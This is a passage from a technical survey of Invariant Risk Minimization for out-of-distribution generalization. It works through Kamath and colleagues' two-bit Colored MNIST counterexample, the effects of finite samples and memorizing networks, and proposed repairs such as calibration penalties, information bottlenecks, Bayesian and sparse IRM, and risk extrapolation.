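The last assumption is demanding because $k$ is at least twice the number of hidden features. With 20 hidden features and two labels, it requires at least 41 combinations, and so at least 21 environments. The linear theorem requires 16 if 15 of the features are environmental. With enough different labels, iCaRL could in principle work with a single environment.

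The assumption also excludes the data model used in Theorem 6.1. In that model, the distribution of the invariant features depends only on the label, so with two labels its parameters cannot vary in enough independent ways. iCaRL needs the distribution of the causes to change between environments, whereas the algorithms that need fewer environments in the linear case rely on that distribution staying the same for each label. The guarantee for iCaRL therefore applies to a different problem and does not contradict the failure of IRM.

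The experimental evidence is mixed. Lu and colleagues took a label with one cause and one effect and passed the cause and effect through a random neural network to produce a ten-dimensional input. They trained on two environments and tested on a third, in which the effect was far noisier. The mean squared error in the test environment was 221 for ERM, 150 for IRM and 28 for iCaRL. iCaRL's error rose to 1,175 when an ordinary generative model replaced the one its theory requires, so the identification step clearly mattered. But the label has mean 0 and variance 1, so always predicting zero would give an error of about 1. All three methods did much worse than that, even though iCaRL comes with a guarantee.

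Later work has weakened the assumptions. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) presents what it describes as the first identifiability result for general changes of environment that allows both nonlinear causal relations and an essentially unrestricted function from hidden features to inputs. Of the two strongest earlier results, one required that function to be linear. The other recovered the causal graph only up to its "moral graph", which links related variables without showing the direction of cause and effect. This matters for invariant prediction because the moral graph may not distinguish a cause of the label from an effect of it.

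Even when the right variables are available, invariance does not identify the direct causes of the label. According to *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026), any set that contains all the direct causes and none of the label's effects, direct or indirect, is also invariant. The direct causes are the smallest such set, and identifying them as such requires the environments to meet two separate conditions.

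## The gap between the principle and its trainable version (2021)

In January 2021, Kamath and colleagues showed that scalar IRM can allow a predictor that full IRM rules out. The same is therefore true of IRMv1, the version people train. This can happen with a single environmental feature that has only two possible values, and it persists with unlimited data and infinitely many training environments. They also found a separate problem with full IRM. Several predictors can be invariant at once, and the wrong one may have the lowest training error.

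Full IRM compares a model with every classifier that could use the same features, whereas scalar IRM compares it only with rescaled versions of itself. If no classifier can improve on a predictor, no rescaling can either, so every predictor that passes the full test also passes the scalar one. But some predictors pass only the scalar test. The 2019 theorem that justified the fixed multiplier does not apply here, because it covers only linear classifiers.

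Restricting the classifier can also cause the opposite error, rejecting an invariant feature, if the featurizer is restricted too. *GRIT* (2025), a paper on learning from matched pairs of examples, notes that the best linear predictor can change between environments even when the label's relation to a feature does not. Suppose the label is always the square of the feature. The best line through the origin then has slope 1 in an environment where the feature is always 1, and slope 2 where it is always 2, so a linear test would reject the feature. A flexible featurizer avoids this problem by computing the square, but it does not prevent the failure that Kamath and colleagues found.

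### The two-bit problem

Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to two bits. The label $Y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first bit, $X_1$, stands for the digit and differs from the label with probability $\alpha$. The second bit, $X_2$, stands for the color and differs from the label with probability $\beta$. The two errors are independent. Only $\beta$ changes between environments, so $X_1$ is the invariant feature and $X_2$ is the environmental one.

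The main example sets $\alpha$ to 0.1 and has two training environments, with $\beta=0.2$ and $\beta=0.25$. The loss is half the squared error. The average label given the first bit alone is $0.9-0.1=0.8$ times that bit, so full IRM outputs ±0.8. Its loss is $\frac12(1-0.8^2)=0.18$ in every environment.

Scalar IRM requires only that multiplying the output $f$ by a number $w$ close to 1 would not reduce the loss. The derivative of $\frac12\mathbb{E}[(wf-Y)^2]$ at $w=1$ is $\mathbb{E}[f^2]-\mathbb{E}[fY]$, so the constraint is

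$$\mathbb{E}[f^2]=\mathbb{E}[fY]\quad\text{in every training environment.}$$

Now consider a predictor that takes its sign from the first bit and its size from whether the bits agree. It outputs ±0.9557 when they agree and ±0.2943 when they differ. It clearly uses the second bit, yet it satisfies the constraint in both environments:

| | $\beta=0.2$ | $\beta=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both bits right | 0.72 | 0.675 |
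| Both bits wrong | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| Only the first bit right | 0.18 | 0.225 |
| Only the second bit right | 0.08 | 0.075 |
| Mean of $f^2$ | 0.74 × 0.9557² + 0.26 × 0.2943² = 0.698 | 0.70 × 0.9557² + 0.30 × 0.2943² = 0.665 |
| Mean of $fY$ | 0.70 × 0.9557 + 0.10 × 0.2943 = 0.698 | 0.65 × 0.9557 + 0.15 × 0.2943 = 0.665 |

In the last row, 0.70 is the probability that both bits are right minus the probability that both are wrong. The other multipliers are calculated the same way.

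The penalty is zero because two errors cancel. The next table compares the predictor's output with the average label, both measured in the direction of the first bit.

| | Output | Average label, $\beta=0.2$ | Average label, $\beta=0.25$ | Average label, $\beta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits agree | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 | 0 |
| Bits differ | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 | 0.976 |

In both training environments, the output is too large when the bits agree and too small when they differ. Scaling all the outputs up would reduce one error and increase the other by an equal amount, so no small rescaling helps. Full IRM also allows classifiers that adjust the two outputs separately. The best such classifier would change 0.294 to 0.385 in the first environment and to 0.5 in the second. No single classifier is optimal in both, so full IRM rules out the predictor.

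This predictor's training losses are 0.151 and 0.167, both below the correct predictor's 0.18, so scalar IRM ranks it higher. Tuning the penalty weight λ cannot fix this, because both predictors have zero penalty. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) make the same point more generally in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, and add that no reweighting of the training environments recovers the correct predictor either.

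In a test environment with $\beta=0.9$, Kamath and colleagues report a loss of 0.38 for scalar IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for full IRM. Direct calculation gives about 0.30 for ERM if both training environments are weighted equally, but the ranking of the three methods is the same. Scalar IRM does worse than ERM because its predictions depend even more on whether the bits agree. ERM outputs about 0.94 when they agree and 0.45 when they differ.

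However, all three predictors take their sign from the first bit, so all three classify 90% of examples correctly in every environment. In this example, the false predictor's only fault is its confidence. When $\beta=0.9$, its confidence is very high when the bits agree, although both labels are then equally likely, and low when they differ, although the first bit is then nearly always right. This would matter to a doctor who acts on a predicted probability, but it would not show up in a benchmark that measures only accuracy.

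### Why more environments may not help

The failure does not depend on the particular pair of environments. Write the predictor as $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$, and let $a=1-2\alpha$ and $b=1-2\beta$ be the correlations of the two bits with the label. The constraint becomes

$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2ab\,w_1w_2=a\,w_1+b\,w_2.$$

Only $b$ changes between environments. For the equation to hold for two different values of $b$, the terms with $b$ must balance separately from the rest:

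$$2a\,w_1w_2=w_2,\qquad w_1^2+w_2^2=a\,w_1.$$

One way to satisfy both equations is to ignore the second bit. This gives the correct predictor, $w_1=a$, and the useless one that always outputs zero. The other way is

$$w_1=\frac{1}{2a},\qquad w_2=\pm\sqrt{\frac12-\frac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, the weights are 0.625 and ±0.331. The positive sign gives the false predictor above, whose outputs are the sum and the difference of the two weights. Since these weights do not depend on $b$, the predictor has zero penalty in every environment with $\alpha=0.1$, including those where the second bit is usually wrong.

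More environments can therefore help only by changing the training error. The false predictor's loss is about $0.085+0.331\beta$, which is below the correct predictor's loss of 0.18 when $\beta$ is below about 0.288. Adding a thousand environments with $\beta$ below 0.28 doesn't change which predictor is selected, because the false predictor has zero penalty and a lower loss than the correct one in each of them. Since the loss is linear in $\beta$, the selection depends only on the average $\beta$. Scalar IRM selects the correct predictor if that average is between about 0.29 and 0.71. Above 0.71, it selects the mirror image of the false predictor, with a negative $w_2$.

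The distance between the environments also makes no difference. Chen and colleagues use $\beta=0.11$ and $\beta=0.4$, which are much further apart than the original pair, but the average of the two values is 0.255 and scalar IRM selects the same false predictor. Adding an environment with $\beta=0.9$ to the original pair helps because it raises the average to 0.45. But ERM then outputs about 0.83 and 0.76, close to the ideal 0.8, so IRM has little left to improve.

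These results do not contradict the theorems for linear models. Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee requires a particular kind of diversity that environments differing only in $\beta$ lack. Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold for a single environmental feature would be two environments, but they assume that features are normally distributed, and a bit is not.

The formula for $w_2$ also shows when the failure can occur. If $\alpha$ is between 0.1464 and 0.8536, the expression under the square root is negative and the false predictors do not exist. Kamath and colleagues credit this closed form to Bottou, one of IRM's inventors. The original Colored MNIST experiment, which established the method's reputation, used an $\alpha$ of 0.25, so scalar IRM and full IRM agree on that problem, at least in this two-bit version with squared loss. The failure appears when the invariant feature is more reliable,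 which one might have expected to make the problem easier.

### Colored MNIST with cleaner labels

Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with neural networks on a matching version of Colored MNIST. With the standard network architecture, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM but did not do worse, a milder result than in the two-bit calculation.

Chen and colleagues later ran experiments on both versions of the dataset, ten times each, following the evaluation procedure of the 2019 paper. The table gives test accuracy in percent. PAIR, their own method, adjusts the penalty weights during training.

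| Method | Original Colored MNIST | Version based on the failure case |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1 | 73.3 |
| IRMv1 | 67.3 | 76.8 |
| Risk extrapolation | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| PAIR | 69.2 | 83.7 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 90 |

IRMv1's lead over ERM falls from 50 points to 3.5, about the size of the variation between runs. The lead shrinks mostly because ERM improves, now that the digit predicts the training labels better than color does. If networks read every digit perfectly, ERM would classify by the digit and reach 90%. It probably scores lower because color decides its prediction when the digit is hard to read.

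Accuracy can also hide IRMv1's failure in neural networks. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trained networks on a similar version of Colored MNIST, with $\alpha=0.1$ and training values of 0 and 0.2 for $\beta$. When they enforced IRMv1's constraint with a more stable optimization method than the usual penalty, the network reached 91% accuracy at $\beta=0.9$, compared with 80% for ERM. But its test loss was 0.47, about twice the 0.24 of a reference model trained on data in which color was uninformative. Their own method was slightly less accurate, at 90%, but had a much lower loss of 0.29.

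IRMv1 with the usual penalty did far worse in Huh and Baidya's experiment, at 52% accuracy. Training often led to a network that outputs zero for every image, which also satisfies the constraint. This is a failure of optimization, because the zero predictor has a higher training error than other predictors that satisfy the constraint.

### Conditions that reject the false predictor

The two-bit example became a test case for alternatives to the scalar constraint. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) restates full IRM's condition in terms of calibration. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that 90% of the patients it gives a 90% chance of illness are ill. If the true rate among those patients is 85% in one hospital and 95% in another, the model probably relies on something specific to each hospital.

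Wald and colleagues prove that a classifier calibrated in every training environment is invariant across them. Conversely, relabeling the outputs of any invariant classifier can make it calibrated in every environment without increasing its squared error. The false two-bit predictor is miscalibrated in both training environments. When the bits differ, its output of 0.294 corresponds to a 65% chance that the first bit is right, but the true chance is 69% in one environment and 75% in the other. A penalty on miscalibration in each environment leaves only the correct predictor and the constant one, and the correct one has the lower training error.

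Their experiments suggest that a low IRMv1 penalty is also a less reliable sign of invariance in practice than low calibration error. They trained 100 Colored MNIST networks with each of three methods and measured calibration error on held-out data from the training environments. Calibration error had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy in the test environment, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty.

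Chen and colleagues keep the IRMv1 penalty and add risk extrapolation's penalty on differences in loss between environments. Only the false predictor's loss differs between the two training environments, so the added penalty separates it from the correct one. They prove that, in two-bit problems with any fixed $\alpha$, the predictors that satisfy the combined conditions are exactly those that satisfy full IRM.

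Huh and Baidya trace the failure to the form of IRM's constraint. Full IRM requires the average label for each output to equal a fixed target, which is the output itself under squared loss, so the average label must be the same in every environment. Scalar IRM requires $\mathbb{E}[fY]$ to equal $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$, which can change between environments. In the worked example, the two are equal within each environment, but their shared value is 0.698 in one and 0.665 in the other. Huh and Baidya's method instead requires $\mathbb{E}[fY]$ to be equal across environments. In the two-bit problem, $\mathbb{E}[fY]$ is $aw_1+bw_2$, which is constant only if $w_2=0$.

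Both remedies need assumptions that IRM was designed to avoid. In the 2019 regression example, the correct rule's error doubles from one environment to the other, so risk extrapolation penalizes the rule. The mean product of the rule's prediction and the label also doubles, so Huh and Baidya's condition rejects the rule. Huh and Baidya acknowledge that their method requires the distributions of the label and of the invariant features to be the same in every environment.

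*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) reports that many later methods build on the penalty in IRMv1, the scalar version of IRM. These methods can fail in the same way as IRMv1 unless they add a condition that rules out cancelling errors.

### Several invariant predictors

Full IRM excludes the false two-bit predictor, but it can still select a poor predictor from those that really are invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments, indexed by a number $\theta$, in which two predictors are invariant. One has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the other has a loss of $0.47+0.09\theta$.

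IRM chooses between invariant predictors by their training error. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, it selects the predictor whose loss varies. That predictor's loss rises to 0.5 in the worst environment of the family, which is no better than always outputting zero, while the other predictor's loss stays at 0.47. The stated goal of IRM is to minimize the worst-case loss, so it selects the wrong predictor here even though it solves its optimization problem exactly.

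An invariant predictor's loss can vary between environments because invariance fixes the average label for each output but not how often each output occurs. For example, suppose a weak clue is always visible and identifies the label correctly 62.5% of the time, while a stronger clue is right 75% of the time but is rarely visible in some environments. Suppose also that the clues' tendency to be wrong together changes between environments, so no rule using both is invariant.

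The best rule based on the weak clue outputs ±0.25 and has a loss of 0.47 everywhere. The best rule based on the strong clue outputs ±0.5 when that clue is visible and 0 otherwise. Its loss is 0.375 when the clue is visible and 0.5 when it isn't. If the strong clue is visible in more than a quarter of the training examples, IRM selects the rule based on it. If the strong clue then disappears, the loss is 0.5. These numbers reproduce the losses in Kamath and colleagues' example, where a higher $\theta$ means the strong clue is visible less often.

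*Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) makes the same observation about invariant predictors in general. An environment can contain more of the examples on which such a predictor does badly, so the predictor's worst-case loss depends on the hardest examples.

The wrong choice in this example adds only 0.03 to a loss that is at best 0.47. Toyota and Fukumizu also object that Kamath and colleagues built their distributions specifically to produce the failure. Toyota and Fukumizu's more optimistic theorem assumes a far larger family of environments, in which only the label's relation to one part of the input, $X_1$, is fixed and the rest of the input, $X_2$, can vary in any way.

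They prove that in such a large family, a continuous featurizer can be invariant only if it ignores $X_2$. If it gave different outputs for two inputs with the same $X_1$ but different values of $X_2$, one could construct two environments. In the first, one value of $X_2$ always accompanies labels in a certain range, and the other value accompanies all other labels. In the second, the two values are swapped. The same output would then imply a label inside the range in one environment and outside it in the other, so the featurizer would not be invariant.

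The best predictor based on all of $X_1$ then has the lowest training error of any invariant predictor, because every invariant featurizer is a function of $X_1$. It also has the lowest worst-case error, because the family includes environments in which $X_2$ is pure noise and no rule can do better. Kamath and colleagues' example is possible because their narrower family allows only the changes that come with different values of $\theta$, and two different predictors remain invariant under those changes.

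### Which environments matter

Kamath and colleagues conclude that the right notion of invariance depends on the environments where the model is meant to work. In the example with two clues, the strong clue is better if it will usually be visible, and the weak clue is better if the strong one might disappear. Both rules are invariant, so invariance does not determine which to use. The training data don't determine it either if they contain only environments where the strong clue is common.

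Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) had already reached a similar view in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*. They represent a problem as a graph of causes and effects, where each kind of change between environments affects particular links. A predictor becomes more stable as it relies on fewer of those links, but its average performance may fall because the links also carry useful information. The right amount of stability therefore depends on how large a change one wants to guard against.

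The right invariance test also depends on which shifts can occur. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) proves that no single conditional independence constraint is valid for every kind of shift. Any algorithm that always enforces the same constraint will, on some dataset, learn a predictor whose risk differs between environments.

In the earlier 2019 regression example, IRM's test accepts the right feature, while a test that compares features given the label rejects it. In the clinical notes example, where the two sites have different proportions of positive cases, IRM's test rejects the telling phrase and the other test accepts it. Choosing the right test requires knowing whether the environments change the causes of the label or the frequency of the label itself.

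## Finite data, large networks and attempted repairs (2020–2026)

Most of the failures described so far would occur even with unlimited data. Real training sets are finite, and many networks are large enough to memorize them, which weakens IRM further. Researchers have proposed a repair for nearly every cause of failure. Several repairs work under stated conditions, but many bring back assumptions that IRM was designed to avoid. The evidence for the repairs comes mostly from their inventors' experiments.

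### Exact invariance disappears in a sample

IRM requires one classifier to be exactly optimal in every training environment. In a finite sample, every measured correlation is a little off, so even an invariant feature seems to vary slightly between environments. Kamath and colleagues show the effect in their two-bit version of Colored MNIST. They start with three environments in which the digit bit is wrong exactly 25% of the time and the color bit is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Scalar IRM finds the correct predictor. When they change the digit's error rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and the color's to 10.5%, 19.5% and 30.2%, scalar IRM outputs zero for every input. Errors of half a percentage point are typical of samples of about 7,500 examples.

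This happens because, for a predictor that adds the two bits with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, each environment restricts the weights to an ellipse. Every ellipse passes through zero and through the best rule that uses the digit alone. In the exact environments that rule is always (0.5, 0), so all three ellipses meet there. In the perturbed environments it is (0.51, 0), (0.49, 0) and (0.498, 0), and the three ellipses share only zero. Without the third perturbed environment, a nonzero solution remains, but it also uses the second bit, with weights of about 0.40 and −0.08.

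IRMv1 is more tolerant than full IRM because it penalizes violations of invariance instead of forbidding them. When the penalty weight λ is small, training on the exact and perturbed environments gives similar predictors. As λ grows, the predictor for the perturbed environments abruptly becomes zero. λ must therefore be large enough to make the model ignore color, but small enough that sampling noise doesn't force the predictor to zero. Kamath and colleagues suggest that increasing λ at the right rate as the sample grows may work. They also suggest accepting any classifier whose loss is within some $\varepsilon$ of the best in each environment, but they leave open how to implement this for full IRM.

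### How much data IRM needs

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares the number of examples needed by ERM with the number needed by a relaxed version of scalar IRM, which allows an average squared gradient of up to $\varepsilon$. The result depends on how the environments differ.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes between environments, but the relation between the full input and the label does not. Both methods then approach the same, correct predictor. Suppose the learner chooses among $|\mathcal{H}|$ candidate models and should come within $\nu$ of the lowest possible error with probability $1-\delta$. The following numbers of examples are enough:

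$$n_{\text{ERM}}=\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},\qquad n_{\text{IRM}}=\max\left\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},\ \frac{16L'^4}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right\}.$$

Here $L$ and $L'$ are bounds on the loss and its gradient. With enough candidate models, the first term in the maximum is larger. For a million candidates and $\delta=0.05$, it exceeds ERM's sample count by 4%. In this setting, IRM therefore needs only slightly more samples than ERM but does not improve on it.

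But if the inputs include effects of the label, or share a hidden common cause with it, ERM relies on environmental features no matter how much data it gets. In the linear case, the relaxed IRM comes within a distance $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the correct coefficients with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, so halving the distance takes sixteen times as much data. If the label depends on its causes through a polynomial of degree $p$, the number of environments must also grow as the $p$-th power of the input dimension.

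This guarantee is consistent with the collapse to zero because Ahuja and colleagues assume that every candidate's coefficient vector exceeds some minimum length, which rules out the zero predictor. They also assume that the correct model is among the candidates and that the environments meet a stronger diversity condition than the one in the 2019 theorem.

Their experiments compare the original Colored MNIST with three variants, with 1,000 to 60,000 training examples. IRM clearly beat ERM on the original. It also beat ERM when color depended on random label flips, with an error rate of 45% against ERM's 70%, though 45% is only slightly better than guessing. IRM also did better on another variant that combined the two mechanisms.

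The remaining variant, which has covariate shift, adds no noise to the labels, so the digit alone determines the label. The researchers select images so that color agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time in training and 10% in testing. Neither method had a clear advantage here. In a later experiment on this variant, ERM reached 60.3% accuracy and IRM 61.5%. In theory, both would ignore color given enough data and a suitable class of models, but these networks clearly did not.

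### Labels that the invariant features fully determine

The covariate-shift variant resembles most hand-labeled datasets. An annotator looks at the cow, not the grass, so the animal's shape determines the label and the background adds no information. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues call such invariant features fully informative in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021). In the original Colored MNIST, the digit is only partially informative, because color carries extra information about which labels the designers flipped.

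Fully informative features are a problem for IRM in classification because a model that makes no errors is optimal in every environment, even if it uses the background. Suppose shape is 1 for cows and 0 for camels, and background is 1 for grass and 0 for sand, with cows usually on grass and camels usually on sand. Consider the rule "cow if shape plus half the background exceeds 0.75". A cow on sand scores 1 and a camel on grass scores 0.5, so the rule is right for every combination of the two values. If IRM counts classification errors, this rule satisfies its constraint in any number of environments. But a camel in front of a background with the value 2, greener than any in training, also scores 1, so the rule labels it a cow.

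Ahuja and colleagues prove that ERM and IRM both succeed in this linear setting if the training data cover every combination of feature values that can occur later, since relying on the background is then harmless. Both fail if the background can take new values. If the invariant features can take new values too, no algorithm can guarantee success, because many class boundaries fit the training data equally well but disagree elsewhere.

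Their repair adds an information bottleneck, which favors features that carry as little information as possible while still predicting the label. In the example, if cows and camels are equally common, shape alone carries one bit of information. Shape together with a background that agrees with it 90% of the time carries about 1.47 bits, so the bottleneck discards the background.

Compression can also favor the wrong features. Suppose the label depends, with some noise, on whether two independent bits differ, and an environmental feature happens to predict the label more accurately in training. The two invariant bits carry twice as much information as the environmental one, so compression alone would prefer the environmental feature. The invariance penalty is then necessary to reject it. The combined method therefore minimizes

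$$\sum_e\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2+\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)\Big].$$

The variance of the output serves as a proxy for its information content, which is hard to compute. For linear models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that an exact version of the combined method succeeds with both kinds of invariant feature. In the fully informative case, they assume that a gap separates the two classes, that the invariant features take no new values, and that the environmental features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus bounded noise. In the partially informative case, the theorem covers regression and requires more than $2d$ environments for inputs of dimension $d$.

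The table gives their test accuracy in percent. COCO is a collection of everyday photographs.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, covariate shift | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Colored MNIST, original | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

The bottleneck improved ERM's accuracy on all four datasets, although 50.2% on the original Colored MNIST is no better than guessing. On the other three, where the labels should depend only on the object, compression without an invariance penalty did best or tied for best. The gains on ordinary photographs are therefore evidence for compression more than for invariance. On Colored MNIST, the researchers also used the 2019 tuning procedure, which relies on the test environment.

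IRM with the bottleneck was less dependable than its theorem suggests. In an artificial version of the cow-and-camel problem with three environments, ERM and IRM had error rates of 42% and 45%, and adding the bottleneck reduced both to zero. With six environments, the error rate with the bottleneck was 2% for ERM but 43% for IRM. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that better tuning would help the combined method on COCO. They acknowledge that existing criticisms of IRMv1's penalty also apply to their method.

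### When a network memorizes its training data

A large network can reach zero training error even on noisy labels by memorizing individual examples. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022) prove in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* that any such model solves both IRM and IRMv1, whichever features it uses. The loss cannot be negative, so a model with zero loss in every environment is optimal in each of them, and its gradient penalty is zero.

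They also trained ERM networks of various sizes on 10,000 or 20,000 Colored MNIST images and recorded an invariance penalty during training without applying it. The penalty rose as the networks learned to use color, then fell to zero as they memorized the images. But changing an image's color could still alter the prediction for 60–70% of test images. The penalty reached zero sooner in larger networks and with less data.

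Memorization does not by itself prove that a better method is impossible. Among the many models that fit the training data perfectly, some may ignore the environmental features, and a clever algorithm might find one. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, show that this can be impossible even for linear classifiers. In their model, an input with label $y=\pm1$ follows

$$x\sim\mathcal{N}\big(y\,\mu_c+y\,\theta\,\mu_s,\ \sigma^2 I\big).$$

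The invariant signal $\mu_c$ is the same in every environment, while $\theta$ sets the strength and sign of the environmental signal $\mu_s$. There are two training environments, and the input has more dimensions than there are training examples. The aim is a low error rate for the worst $\theta$ between −1 and 1.

Their theorem describes settings in which three results each hold with probability at least 99%. A simple average of the labeled inputs separates the training data perfectly. A two-stage method that does not always separate the training data achieves arbitrarily low worst-case error. Every learned classifier that separates the training data by more than a small margin has a worst-case error of at least 50%.

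In so many dimensions, the training data cover only a few directions, and any guess outside them is almost certainly irrelevant to both signals. The useful part of the classifier is therefore a weighted sum of training examples. To fit each example from the first environment with some margin, the sum must give enough weight to those examples, all of which contain $\mu_s$. If the resulting classifier is at least as aligned with $\mu_s$ as with $\mu_c$, some value of $\theta$ cancels its signal entirely. The ideal classifier $\mu_c$ also separates the training data, but the learner cannot distinguish it from the other classifiers that do.

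With 800 examples in the first environment, where $\theta=1$, and 100 in the second, the theorem applies only if $\theta$ in the second is above about −0.04. It therefore does not cover a second environment of that size in which the shortcut clearly reverses. The theorem is also limited to linear models, although Wald and colleagues argue that methods that fail there are unlikely to succeed in harder settings.

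They ran simulations with those sample sizes and $\theta=0$ in the second environment. IRMv1, risk extrapolation, CORAL and two other methods had higher worst-case accuracy than ERM when the inputs had few dimensions. As the dimension grew past about 100, the methods began to fit the training data perfectly and lost their advantage, and IRM became almost indistinguishable from ERM.

The two-stage method avoids this by applying the invariance penalty to a model with only two weights. It uses half of the data to train one classifier per environment, then uses the other half to choose the weights that combine them. If $\theta$ is 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second, subtracting half of the first classifier from the second cancels $\mu_s$ and keeps half of $\mu_c$. In the simulations, the second stage used risk extrapolation's penalty, which had failed when applied to the whole model,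 and the method stayed robust as the dimension grew.

Wald and colleagues then tried a related approach on Waterbirds that penalizes differences in the false negative rate between backgrounds. Applied to the full classifier, the penalty stopped working at about 1,000 features. The two-stage version reduced the gap between backgrounds by about 20% on average, regardless of the number of features. The same principle may help explain why IRM did so well in the text experiments that trained only a linear classifier.

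### Bayesian and sparse variants

Lin and colleagues propose to counter overfitting by estimating a whole distribution of plausible classifiers instead of a single best one. They do this for each environment separately, giving $q^e$, and for the pooled data, giving $q$. Their penalty for environment $e$, whose data are $D^e$, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q^e}\big[\ln p(D^e\mid w,\Phi)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[\ln p(D^e\mid w,\Phi)\big],$$

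which measures how much better the environment's own classifiers fit its data than the shared ones do. With few examples the distributions are wide, so chance differences between environments count for less. If the features contain nothing environmental, the penalty approaches zero as the data grow.

The argument for this penalty assumes that invariant features have the same distribution in every environment, which IRM does not require. The Bayesian treatment also covers only the classifier, so a featurizer that memorized every training label would give nearly the same classifier in each environment and largely avoid the penalty.

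Lin and colleagues report large improvements over existing IRM methods on four datasets. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) points out that such accuracy figures do not measure how invariant the learned features are, and instead compares the variants by the calibration of their predicted probabilities.

Another approach is to make the network smaller. In *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) observe that large networks are easier to train but make IRM generalize worse. Their method trains a large network while limiting how many of its connections it may use, and they report gains of up to 29% over earlier methods.

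According to Du and Banerjee's 2025 paper *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, the original analysis of this method confused quantities measured on the sample with their true values. It therefore missed that the amount of data needed depends on the total number of features. Du and Banerjee find that this dependence is only logarithmic, so going from a thousand features to a million would roughly double the amount of data needed. The dependence on the number of invariant features is polynomial.

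An exact search is still impractical, since there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 features out of 1,000. Du and Banerjee instead use a fast method on the last layer of an already trained network, repeatedly taking a gradient step and keeping only the largest coefficients. They prove that this method recovers the invariant features under standard assumptions, and report better results than earlier IRM methods, including the sparse one. In their data model, the invariant features again have the same distribution in every environment.

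*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian inference to select features, inferring a probability distribution over possible sets of invariant features. This distribution shows how uncertain the selection is, which a penalty does not. However, like invariant causal prediction, the method requires meaningful features as input.

Independent evidence on most of these repairs is scarce. The 2026 comparison by Tan and colleagues covers nineteen algorithms, including ordinary IRM but not its bottleneck, Bayesian or sparse versions.

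### Balancing the penalty against training error

Even when the penalty is informative, it conflicts with the risk term in the objective. In the 2019 regression example, the causal rule has the lowest objective value only if λ is large. But sampling noise makes a large λ harmful, and there is no guarantee that an intermediate value will work.

Pareto IRM, the 2022 method that improved on IRMv1 in both versions of Colored MNIST, treats training error and the invariance penalties as separate goals. Minimizing a weighted sum of the two finds only points where the boundary of the achievable combinations bulges toward zero, so no fixed λ can reach a good compromise where the boundary curves away from zero. Pareto IRM adjusts the weights during training so that it can reach such points, but the user must still specify how much each goal matters.

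Poor training and testing can also hide what a method does. In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023), Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had overlooked the effect of batch size, the number of examples the optimizer uses at each step. Small batches improved results. They also warned that a badly chosen test environment can make a model falsely appear invariant. In Colored MNIST, for example, a model that had learned the reverse of the training color rule would score 90% in the usual test environment, while the best invariant model would score 75%. Testing in several environments would reveal that the first model relies on color.

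### Other objectives

Risk extrapolation, which Krueger and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the condition on classifiers with a condition on errors. It assumes that differences among the training environments may continue further in the same direction. If a model's risks are 0.10 and 0.20 in two environments, moving beyond the second by the same distance gives 0.30, and the method minimizes this extrapolated risk. A model with a risk of 0.16 in both environments has a higher average, but its extrapolated risk is only 0.16. The usual version, V-REx, is simpler and, as Lin and colleagues describe it, penalizes the variance of the risks:

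$$\sum_e R^e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(f)\big).$$

V-REx penalizes even the correct predictor if its error varies between environments, as in the 2019 regression example. The method also fails when a network memorizes its training data, because the training risks are then all zero and have no variance to penalize.

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* applies the same idea to IRMv1, extrapolating the gradient penalty instead of the risk. This is meant to imitate a more diverse set of environments and so reduce overfitting to the few available ones. The paper reports improvements in small artificial problems and with large networks. But extrapolation can only exaggerate existing differences, so it cannot expose a shortcut that behaves identically in every training environment.

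IRM games turn the constraint into a game. Each environment is a player with its own classifier, and the model predicts with the average of these classifiers. The players take turns changing their own classifiers to reduce the averaged classifier's error in their own environments. If no player can reduce this error further, the averaged classifier is optimal in every environment, as IRM requires.

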